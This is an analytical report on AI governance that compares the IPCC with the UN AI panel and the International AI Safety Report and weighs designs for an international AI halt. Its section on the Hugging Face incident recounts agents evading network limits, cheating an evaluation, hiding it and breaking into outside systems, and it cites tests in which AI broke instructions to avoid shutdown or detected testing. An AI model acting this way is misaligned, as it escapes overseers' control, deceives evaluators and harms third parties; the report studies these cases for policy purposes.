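The scientists who advise governments on the ozone layer do similar work to the IPCC, but governments do not approve their reports line by line. Governments have still used those reports to justify binding cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. So a scientific body can be credible with governments without line-by-line approval, at least when industry has substitutes to sell.

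Government approval doesn't guarantee success either. IPBES, an international panel on biodiversity, copied the IPCC's method, and few people outside the field have heard of it. The UN Environment Programme also submits the summary of its *Global Environment Outlook* to governments for approval. In October 2025, governments failed to agree on a summary after disputes about fossil fuels and plastics, and the programme published the full report without one that December.

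Open review is a more likely source of the IPCC's credibility, especially among other scientists. The 2021 report on physical science received 78,007 comments from experts and governments, and the IPCC published them with the authors' replies. A critic who thinks the authors ignored an objection can look it up. Review didn't prevent the mistake in the Himalayan paragraph, but it lets outsiders find out afterwards what went wrong, which is a good reason for trust.

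IPCC authors are also volunteers, so the panel can't easily use pay to influence their conclusions. Sceptics answer that scientists who depend on research grants benefit if climate change looks serious, but that suspicion would apply to almost anyone who knows the subject.

The accuracy of the IPCC's projections ought to matter most. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020) checked 17 projections of global warming that scientists had made between 1970 and 2007, including those in the IPCC's first four reports. Ten matched the temperatures that followed, and 14 did once the researchers adjusted for the difference between assumed and actual emissions. The IPCC also underestimated sea level rise, though its critics expect it to exaggerate. Its best estimate for 1993 to 2011 was 2 millimetres a year, but satellites measured about 3.2 millimetres a year.

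But a good record can't explain how the IPCC first became credible. Governments signed the climate convention in 1992, two years after the IPCC's first report and before anyone could have checked its projections. Approval may have mattered most in those years, when governments had little else to go on except the authors' reputations. They would have just as little to go on when judging a new panel on AI.

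### The United States leaves

A government can also approve the IPCC's summaries and still leave. American delegates joined the consensus on every major IPCC summary up to 2023. On 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC, the climate convention and 64 other bodies that his administration considered contrary to American interests.

The IPCC has no formal procedure for leaving because it isn't a treaty. A government stops attending, nominating authors and paying, and Carbon Brief reports that the United States had been doing this since early 2025. US officials missed the session in Hangzhou that March, the country's first absence since 1988. NASA ended its contract to support the group working on the emissions report, and abolished the post of chief scientist, which had been held by the group's co-chair, Kate Calvin.

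American scientists are still involved. The three main reports have 55 authors from American institutions. Other organisations nominated them after the government declined to, and universities and charities are raising money for their travel. The government's own funding is harder to replace. According to Carbon Brief, the United States has supplied about $67 million, which is around 30% of all the voluntary contributions the IPCC has ever received and over four times as much as the European Union has given. But other countries made up the difference when Trump cut the payments in 2017.

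The worst consequence for the ownership argument may come later. If the United States stays away, it will have no say over the wording of the next summaries, and a future American government could truthfully say that the country never approved them. Chris Field, a former co-chair who defended the approval process, called the withdrawal a "self-inflicted wound" to American prestige.

### The dispute over dates

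Governments that stay in the IPCC can use the consensus rule to delay reports that they couldn't easily rewrite. IISD's *IPCC 63 reveals entrenched positions on AR7 workplan* calls the dispute over the current timetable unprecedented in the IPCC's history, since governments settled the dates of the two previous rounds with little difficulty. After governments failed for the fifth time to agree on the timetable, in Bangkok in March 2026, IPCC chair Jim Skea said the formal decisions there had served "more to postpone the decision making" than to decide anything, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC frustrating and disappointing meeting leaves AR7 timeline in deadlock*.

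The difficulty goes back to 2017. The IPCC usually takes about seven years to complete a round of reports, but the Paris Agreement calls for a stocktake every five. According to Bomzan (2026), *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, a task group considered shortening the rounds to five years, lengthening them to ten with updates in between, or keeping their current length and adding special reports. The group could not agree on a recommendation.

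In Addis Ababa in October 2026, a contact group reduced seven possible timetables to four:

| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Cutting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The technical work of the stocktake ends in June 2028, and governments draw their political conclusions at a summit late that year. Antigua and Barbuda had proposed finishing all three reports by April, but that proposal was dropped. Under every remaining option, only the report on physical science would be ready for the technical work, so the two camps were mainly arguing about whether ministers would have the other two in time for the summit.

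Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Syria and Belarus wanted those two in 2029, according to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions*. India questioned whether scientists from developing countries could participate meaningfully, and argued that the IPCC exists to inform the world about warming in general, not to serve one diplomatic process. Saudi Arabia complained that small governments could not keep up with overlapping reviews and crowded approval sessions. Kenya also put the representation of developing countries first. Blick's *Bisbille au Giec sur le calendrier de son nouveau rapport* reported that a later date would also leave room for newer research, including more by scientists in developing countries.

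Ministers from 35 mostly European and small-island states answered in a letter that separating UN climate policy from the IPCC's evidence would undermine efforts to deal with climate change. They blamed governments with "entrenched interests", according to AFP's *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports* (2026). After the talks broke down, nearly 120 of the 664 authors wrote that an assessment could not serve its purpose if it was published after the decisions it was meant to inform, according to UA.News' *IPCC scientists continue AR7 work despite deadlock*.

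The Earth Negotiations Bulletin observed in 2025 that both camps say they are defending developing countries. The case for more time has some merit, because developing countries get funding for only one delegate each, and when the Addis Ababa meeting overran, some delegates from poor and island states had to leave to catch their flights. But a nine-month delay would not fund a second delegate. Governments discussed funding one, which could have raised the cost of finishing the reports by up to a quarter, but didn't adopt the idea. Zambia thought the IPCC could meet the 2028 date and still include everyone if it avoided overlapping reviews and gave developing countries more support. Guinea, Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of Congo took similar positions, and the group of least developed countries deplored the lack of a decision.

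Some governments probably give this reason sincerely, and others because it is convenient. Kenya has little oil to protect, while Saudi Arabia has a great deal and rarely struggles to be heard at approval sessions.

When talks resumed online in December, the countries opposed to the 2028 dates first proposed a partial budget that would have limited the IPCC's work. A French diplomatic source told La Nación that they gave way after countries from five continents united against them and China joined the majority. China had earlier supported Kenya's request for more time and resources, according to Europa Press.

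The IPCC announced on 4 December that work could continue on all the planned reports, and Skea called the agreement an encouraging sign of the organisation's resilience. But governments put off funding for some of the meetings that authors need to prepare the main reports, according to UA.News' *Grupa klimatyczna ONZ odroczyła finansowanie kluczowych spotkań*. Skea had warned in April that publication by the end of 2028 would require a decision on the dates before the end of 2026, Carbon Brief reported. Governments have now postponed that decision until they meet in Singapore in March 2027. Opponents of the early timetable may therefore get their way without persuading the others. A panel that had to warn governments about a dangerous AI system might not be able to wait a year, as climate scientists can.

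## Which experts could judge that AI has become too dangerous, and who trusts them?

Two international groups of experts already assess the risks of AI, and neither needs governments to agree on the wording of its reports. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI panel), which the UN set up in 2025. The other writes the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a summit hosted by the British government. Both have described how AI could go badly wrong, but neither has estimated how likely a catastrophe is. Individual AI researchers have made estimates, but these differ widely.

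### The International AI Safety Report

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments agreed to support a review of research on the risks of advanced AI. The review's leader is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who has won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in his field. The first full edition came out in January 2025. The second, published in February 2026, is 220 pages long and has contributions from 100 experts, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*. The reports cover dangers ranging from deepfakes and lost jobs to new biological weapons.

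They also warn that safety testing is getting harder, because AI models increasingly detect when they are being tested. This would be a serious problem for a body that could halt AI, since its inspectors might pass a system that behaved well only during the inspection.

More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, who comment on drafts but can't veto the text. The reviewers also included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The British government provides the staff. The United States backed the first edition but declined to back the second.

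### The UN AI panel

The UN panel has a firmer legal basis. Its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 experts who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects in one report a year, and can add "thematic briefs" when they think it necessary. Like the IPCC's authors, they are supposed to inform policy without prescribing it.

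The UN General Assembly adopted this resolution without a vote in August 2025. The UN then held an open call for candidates, and governments could also nominate people. The UN's telecommunications agency, its cultural agency and its technology office reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, and Secretary-General António Guterres then chose 40 names, Inquirer reported. He could pick no more than two people with the same nationality or employer, and he had to consider regional and gender balance.

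Agreement broke down when the General Assembly had to appoint the panel's experts. The United States demanded a recorded vote in February 2026, and the list passed by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against it, but 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. Ukraine abstained, and its representative said that the expert nominated by Russia might have a conflict of interest because of his links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

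The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Another American official said that the United States would not "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. But the panel can only advise. The objection resembles the American complaint that the amended health regulations would let the WHO order lockdowns, and it suggests that even an advisory body can provoke fears of world government.

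The panel's membership doesn't reflect where companies build AI. The United States and China have two members each, and African countries have eight. The panel's preliminary report quotes estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15% (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Nationality is only a rough guide to where members work. Adji Bousso Dieng, from Senegal, teaches at Princeton, and Rita Orji, from Nigeria, teaches at a Canadian university.

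The members elected Bengio as one co-chair and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as the other.

### The preliminary report

The members first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report in July, in time for a new UN conference on governing AI. By then they had held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The panel worked far faster than the IPCC does. This speed suits a technology that changes within months, but it meant that the panel published first and planned to consult outside experts widely afterwards.

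The central warning of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, on its *Preliminary Report* page, was that safeguards can't keep pace with what AI can do. Much of the concern is about AI agents, which plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. The panel cited research in which the length of certain software tasks the leading systems could complete had doubled every four to seven months. It found no scientific guarantee that agents would obey instructions, and growing evidence that some already did not. In laboratory tests, AI systems had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel thought the widening gap between capabilities and safeguards "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but its executive summary gives no probability for them.

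It also described an "evidence dilemma." Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. The WHO faced the same dilemma in January 2020.

Most governments could not easily check the panel's work. According to the panel, most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most advanced models. These countries have the most to gain from deferring to experts, on Raz's account of authority, but they are also the least able to tell whether the experts deserve that deference.

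The report omits military AI because the panel's founding resolution excludes it. This is a large gap for anyone considering a halt, because fear of a rival's military advantage is one of the main reasons a government might refuse to stop.

### The Hugging Face incident

The first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, was published on 21 September 2026 and dealt with a security failure at OpenAI. Between May and July, OpenAI was training and testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. According to the brief, the agents got round restrictions on their network access, communicated across test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated in an evaluation and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.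 No human directed the individual steps. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reported that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses *loss of control* to mean that people can no longer reliably steer, restrain or shut down an autonomous AI system. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio named three conditions that could lead to it: a goal that conflicts with what people intended, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now occurred together in a real system.

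The panel's most immediate conclusion was that OpenAI had neglected basic security. Its more serious concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. If an agent gives a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge, better training can correct it. But if it is pursuing the wrong goal, better planning skills can help it reach that goal, according to passages from the brief quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. The panel therefore concluded that OpenAI's success in stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones.

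It did not predict a severe loss of control or give a probability or date for one, but it also did not treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI would stay controllable. It described methods that industries such as aviation and nuclear power use to manage dangerous systems, but made no recommendations, leaving governments to decide whether to copy them.

The brief therefore gives no value for *p* that a government could use to apply a halt threshold. The panel had good reason to omit one, because a single incident can show that something is possible without showing how often it will happen or how bad it will get. But a body with the power to order a halt would have to choose a value.

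Some specialists dispute that the agents escaped human control. OpenAI had told the agents to score as well as possible on a hacking test. In July Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, blamed a faulty reward function, the rule for scoring an AI system's success. According to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, she argued that phrases such as "loss of human control" confuse such a fault with autonomy.

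The two accounts overlap, since the panel also discusses how agents learn to earn rewards in ways their makers didn't intend. But they lead to different responses. If OpenAI mainly built a bad test, it needs better scoring and stronger barriers. If ordinary training tends to produce agents that evade control, stronger barriers may only delay the problem, and the case for stopping the training is much better.

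The panel had to rely on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and wider research. The panel has no right to inspect a company, just as the WHO had no right to inspect Wuhan. OpenAI published an account only after Hugging Face had detected and announced the break-in. If the agents had attacked nobody outside OpenAI, the panel might never have heard about them.

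Guterres endorsed the brief the same day. Also that day, 22 countries, encouraged by the leaders of Finland and Norway, declared that AI must remain under human direction and control. Guterres drew attention to a call for governments to explore an international institution that would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passed agreed capability levels.

### Governments at arm's length

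Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, but the panel's founding resolution includes no such step. The co-chairs update the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views, but the panel decides what to publish. This helped it issue the brief about two months after OpenAI disclosed the incident, which is less time than IPCC members have spent disagreeing about dates.

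Governments disagreed about how independent the UN's AI panel should be. Oweke writes in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted more say in nominating experts and a limited channel for governments to guide the panel's administration, while the Global North "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Oweke, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, so he knows the dispute from one side.

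The developing countries' worry was reasonable, because rich countries can influence a scientific panel without any formal role when their universities and companies employ so many of the scientists. Crippa and Bayer found something like this in the IPCC's written review. A government with few AI researchers may need a formal role to be heard at all. But the United States and China would have the same role and could use it to protect their own companies.

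Governments also failed to agree on detailed rules for the panel, so the resolution leaves most of its working methods open. The IPCC's member governments set such rules together. Oweke thinks the panel's 40 experts, most of whom know little about UN politics, will find it hard to write their own rules while producing an annual report. When the General Assembly appointed them, Britain's representative urged them to publish their procedures for using evidence and handling disagreement.

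Oweke also notes that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The panel released its brief on Hugging Face as an "advance unedited version". If a panel could trigger a halt, it might well do so based on a brief it had checked less thoroughly than its annual reports.

### Who checks the panel?

Four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to Oweke. A body that excluded everyone in the industry would lose people who know the most advanced systems firsthand. But these members could be judging their own employers' products, and a finding that led to a halt could cost those employers a lot of money.

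The panel says every member has promised not to accept instructions from a government or anyone else, but this promise doesn't address the influence of shares, bonuses or hopes of promotion. The founding resolution requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and to keep doing so once appointed, but it doesn't require anyone to publish these disclosures.

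In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026), Tucker, Dignum and colleagues say the panel should publish its members' declarations of interest. All five authors work at Umeå University in Sweden, and Dignum served on the UN advisory group that recommended creating the panel, so they are not opponents of the panel itself. They note that the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and that the WHO discloses its advisers' interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. In July the UN panel named its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but it did not disclose how much each gave or on what conditions.

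Tucker and colleagues argue that outsiders can't check whether anybody has captured the panel, though they say this is no evidence that anybody has. Their argument is strong, because publishing the declarations would take little effort and would protect honest members from suspicion.

They also accuse the panel of relying on a kind of evidence it criticises. The panel warned that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet its claims about what AI can do rest heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. A company may exaggerate its system's abilities to impress investors, or play down its dangers to avoid regulation. The panel could not discard this evidence, since hardly anyone else has access to the systems, but it could explain how much it discounts companies' claims.

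The resolution asks the panel to assess research, and the panel says its job is to record where scientists agree and where they don't. But in July it reported a "broad consensus" and added that no member was expected to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues complain that this obscures disagreements that readers need to see. The ozone treaty's technology panel already includes minority views in its reports. On a question as disputed as loss of control, if ten of 40 members dissented, a government would learn much more from that count than from the phrase "broad consensus".

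Another complaint is that the panel stresses catastrophic risk from the most advanced systems and gives less space to the harms existing AI already causes. Tucker and colleagues think this matches the research interests of its most prominent members, though they don't question anyone's integrity. In October 2025 Bengio signed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. A sceptic could fairly wonder whether a panel he co-chairs would ever report that the danger had been exaggerated. But his opinion is public, so readers can allow for it more easily than for an undisclosed shareholding.

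They also fear that the panel could encourage governments to act arbitrarily if it dismisses existing laws as inadequate. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce used an export-control order to make Anthropic switch off two of its models worldwide, and reversed the order 18 days later. No statutory process governed either step, according to Tucker and colleagues.

The panel has since settled one of their questions. In July they thought it unclear whether governments could filter its reports, but in September the panel stated that its findings are not subject to UN review or approval. Its statement did not mention members' financial interests.

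### Two other designs

The political scientists Julia Morse, Robert Trager and Ranjit Lall have proposed a scientific body in which states would sit on an advisory council. This could partly meet developing countries' demand for a voice without letting any government veto the body's wording. If the scientists had to respond publicly to the council's advice, outsiders could see who had asked for a change and why it was accepted or refused. Otherwise, powerful governments would probably get a better hearing than weak ones, as they might without a council.

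A 2024 proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another American think tank, would separate two jobs that the UN panel now combines. The UN would lead a broad assessment of AI's opportunities and risks, in which many governments could take part. Independent scientists would write a narrower, more technical assessment of the risks of advanced AI. Political disputes over the UN's assessment would then be less likely to delay or weaken the scientists' assessment.

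Something close to this now exists, with the UN panel doing the broad work and the International AI Safety Report the narrow. In principle, each could catch the other's mistakes. But Bengio leads the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, and the panel's preliminary report cites the Safety Report as evidence. If both reached the same alarming conclusion, governments would not have two fully independent opinions.

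### How far apart are AI researchers?

Redesigning a panel can't make its members agree. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey on the subject, questioning 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. They asked different groups to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

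| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Future AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Humans' inability to control AI causes the same outcome | 10% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

The estimates in the first two rows can't both be right, because a catastrophe caused by losing control of AI is one kind of AI catastrophe and can't be more likely than all kinds together. Yet the researchers who read the narrower question gave a median twice as high, probably because mentioning loss of control made such a catastrophe easier to imagine. Estimates that vary this much with the wording aren't firm, although the researchers may still be right that the risk is serious.

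The researchers' answers also varied widely. The means were higher than the medians, at about 14% to 19%, because a minority thought disaster quite likely. Only about 15% of those invited took part, and people worried about AI may have been more likely to reply.

The last two rows come from a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record of predicting events over the next year or two. They and the AI specialists spent months exchanging arguments, but their views hardly converged. It isn't obvious which group to believe, since the specialists know more about AI and the superforecasters have better records, but on more ordinary questions about the much nearer future.

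In the earlier example, a halt was justified if the chance of catastrophe exceeded 4%. A panel using the AI researchers' median of 5% would order a halt, while one using the specialists' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38% would let development continue. Using the researchers' average instead of their median would make the case for a halt look far stronger. These surveys asked about different outcomes and periods, so no panel should use their figures this way. But the choice of whom to count as an expert, and how to combine their answers, could determine the panel's decision before anyone had examined a particular system.

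A smaller survey suggests why they disagree. Severin Field questioned 111 AI experts for a 2025 paper and found that they tended to see AI as either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent. While 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. Reading more about them may make experts worry more, or those who find the subject unconvincing may not bother to read about it.

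All these answers predate the Hugging Face incident, and no comparable survey of researchers appears to have come out since. Climate scientists, by contrast, disagree about how fast the planet will warm, but nearly all agree that it is warming and that people are the cause.

### Whom do people trust?

Americans think less well of AI scientists than of climate scientists or scientists in general, according to a 2025 article in *PNAS Nexus* by researchers at the Annenberg Public Policy Center. The main reason was a perceived lack of prudence, as many people thought AI scientists' work was having unintended consequences.

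The same study found that public opinion of AI scientists was less divided by party than public opinion of climate scientists. An AI panel would therefore start with less goodwill than the IPCC but fewer committed opponents. Opinion could still split by party within a few years, as it did over the CDC.

AI experts are also much more hopeful about AI than the public. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024 and published the results in April 2025. It found that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The two groups were closer on regulation. More than half of each worried that the government would not go far enough, and more than half had little or no confidence that it would regulate AI effectively.

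People seem to want independent experts to test AI and public authorities to have the power to stop it. In a Gallup poll of spring 2025, 72% of Americans said that independent experts should carry out safety tests, far more than chose the government or the companies. In a British survey published in March 2025 by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 88% thought it important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. But a British regulator withdrawing a dangerous product is a much smaller step than a world body halting the development of AI.

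People also trust some public authorities more than others. In 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI. In the median country, 55% trusted their own government, 53% the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. Most of the companies that a halt would affect are in the United States and China.

There appears to be no published polling on whether people trust the UN AI panel or the International AI Safety Report. The comparison with climate scientists uses American data, and there seems to be nothing similar for most of the world. Pollsters tend to ask about "AI scientists" as one group, although some build advanced systems for companies and others want to stop that work. People who distrust the first group might trust the second, or might think that both exaggerate what AI can do.

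## Should scientists be able to order an AI halt, or only to advise one?

People seem to want public authorities in charge of stopping AI, but those authorities may delay after a warning, as most governments did in February 2020. Some people who worry about advanced AI have therefore proposed giving experts or international bodies a direct role in a halt. They disagree about whether experts should start a halt, keep it going or help decide when it may end.

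### Chips that need permission

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggested in *d/acc* (2025) that manufacturers could build a component into industrial AI chips that would stop them automatically unless three major international bodies, at least one with no military ties, all signed an electronic approval each week. The approval would work for every chip or for none, so nobody could exempt an army or a favoured company. He wanted a halt that could cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

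Buterin would support this only if he became convinced that holding people legally liable for the harm their AI does was not enough. He calls the measure a stopgap, because a task that needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop in five years. He doesn't name the three bodies or say that scientists would run them.

Under his rule, keeping AI running takes three approvals, so stopping it takes only one refusal. Suppose that in a year without any real danger, each body has a 5% chance of refusing by mistake, and that when there is a real danger, each has a 30% chance of signing anyway. If they judge independently, the voting rule makes an enormous difference:

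| Rule for stopping AI | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of missing a real danger |
|---|---|---|
| One refusal is enough (Buterin's rule) | 14% | 3% |
| Two of the three must refuse | 0.7% | 22% |
| All three must refuse | 0.01% | 66% |

If governments had to approve a halt by consensus, as they do IPCC summaries, the result would resemble the last row, but with many more votes to win. Buterin's rule suits someone who fears a missed danger far more than a needless halt. Its advantage shrinks if the three bodies aren't independent. If they all relied on the same scientific report, they would tend to make the same mistake in the same week.

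### A ban that scientists could help to lift

The Statement on Superintelligence, which Bengio signed in October 2025, calls for a ban that scientists would have a part in ending, rather than starting. The ban would be lifted only when there is broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in", according to Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The institute, which organised the statement, is a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI.

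Scientists could prolong such a ban by continuing to disagree, but they couldn't end it without the public's support. One signatory argues in *The perpetual technological cage* that everyone would share the risks of superintelligence but not everyone would share the benefits, so nobody should develop it without a global consensus. This is a reason to ask for people's consent even if the scientists are right.

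The statement doesn't specify who would impose the ban, who would declare that scientists agreed, or how anyone would measure public support. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the organisers' own polling found 64% agreed with their position and 5% supported the status quo. But people who endorse a principle in a poll haven't said how much income they would give up for it, or whose judgement they would accept about when to stop.

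### A draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, has published a much fuller plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop work towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Earlier proposals include *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

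The MIRI draft fixes its main limit in advance. Nobody could train a new system using more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the individual sums a computer performs. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times as many. Training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either could refuse. Nobody could keep a cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s outside a monitored building. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need two years to reach the main limit.

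Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a system can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. A limit on operations weakens as training methods improve. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous amount every year. At that rate, a developer could reach the same level after two years with a ninth of the operations, and the limit would have to fall just as fast to give the same protection. The draft therefore also restricts some AI research and allows the limits to be changed quickly.

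Experts would gain the most power from those quick changes. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, check their use and monitor research. If waiting posed a security risk, its Director-General could change the limits at once. The change would last thirty days, after which the United States and China would both have to approve it. The technical body could also pause a training run it was monitoring if the system began to look dangerous.

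The draft gives each of the two powers a veto over the technical body's decisions but does not say whether either could use it during the thirty days. A veto on the second day would make the emergency power almost worthless. The two powers would also fund the regular budget and appoint the Director-General, whom they could dismiss if they both agreed. Relying on two funders could expose the body to the same problems the WHO has had from depending on a few large donors.

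Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist. They also accept that governments could abuse the power to monitor training and track researchers, but they answer that without a treaty, one to ten people might control superintelligence. Only readers who already expect someone to build superintelligence soon will find that answer persuasive.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds a similar gap in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI that inspired the draft. The book argues at length that superintelligence would be catastrophic, but makes a much less complete case that a treaty is the best remedy or that governments must adopt one now. Scientists could be right about a danger and still choose the wrong way to deal with it.

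### The suspension of June 2026

The US government stopped two advanced AI models in a day. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5.21 p.m. on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic said that to be sure of complying, it had to switch both models off for all its customers. Fable had been publicly available for three days, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026).

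The government feared that hostile users could get round Fable's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reported that the warning came from Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find, and that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. The company agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe systems, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts. Anthropic had just lost its main product, so it could be expected to object. But the risks it then worked on with the government remained undisclosed, so outsiders can't test either account.

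On 26 June the government let selected organisations use Mythos again, including more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned the next day. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reserved the right to bring the controls back.

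It is hard to say whether this was a false alarm. Anthropic had added safeguards before the government lifted the controls, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. The suspension worked if those safeguards closed a dangerous gap, but it mostly inconvenienced customers if the models were already about as safe as their competitors, as Anthropic claimed.

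The suspension also drew political criticism. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI. According to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze*, investors and technology executives complained that the suspension gave Chinese competitors time to catch up.

This was far smaller than the AI halts that campaigners want, because it stopped people from using two models but did not restrict training. It is still useful evidence about how companies respond to commands and advice. Officials had reportedly asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and the company had resisted. When the White House later asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model, OpenAI, which had just seen what the government could do to a competitor, complied while saying that it disliked the process.

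### Which bodies can act quickly?

Supporters of expert command often argue that governments would be too slow. The record is less flattering to experts than one might expect:

| Decision or document | Time taken |
|---|---|
| US order against two Anthropic models | Three days after Fable's public release, with effect the same day |
| IPCC approval of a summary | About a week, after years of drafting |
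| WHO declaration of an emergency over COVID-19 | Eight days from the first committee meeting |
| UN AI panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident | About ten weeks after the incident in July |
| Adjustment to the ozone treaty | Normally six months from official notice to legal effect |

These times measure different things. The IPCC spends its week on wording that authors have already prepared, and the WHO's declaration didn't require anyone to stop anything. The UN panel was writing its first brief, mostly from other people's investigations, and wasn't designed for emergencies. An expert body with inspectors and staff on call could be much faster.

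Still, the only halt in the table came from a government, which acted sooner than any of the scientists did. Experts also contributed to the WHO's delay, since they met on the first day and couldn't agree. The harder problem is that governments may not want to stop an AI system, even though they can do it in an afternoon.

### The case for letting scientists command

A government that hosts the leading AI companies has the same political reasons to wait that governments had in February 2020, and it could also lose a military advantage by stopping them. Scientists on an international panel have their own interests, but few of them would have to weigh the risk of losing an election or a war.

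Governments could bind themselves in advance by giving a scientific panel the power to order a halt, much as they give central banks power over interest rates. No government would then have to persuade its rivals to stop in an emergency. Governments might also accept orders from the panel more readily than orders from a competitor. If European lawmakers resented an American decision to suspend two American models, the Chinese government would be very unlikely to stop its own companies at Washington's request.

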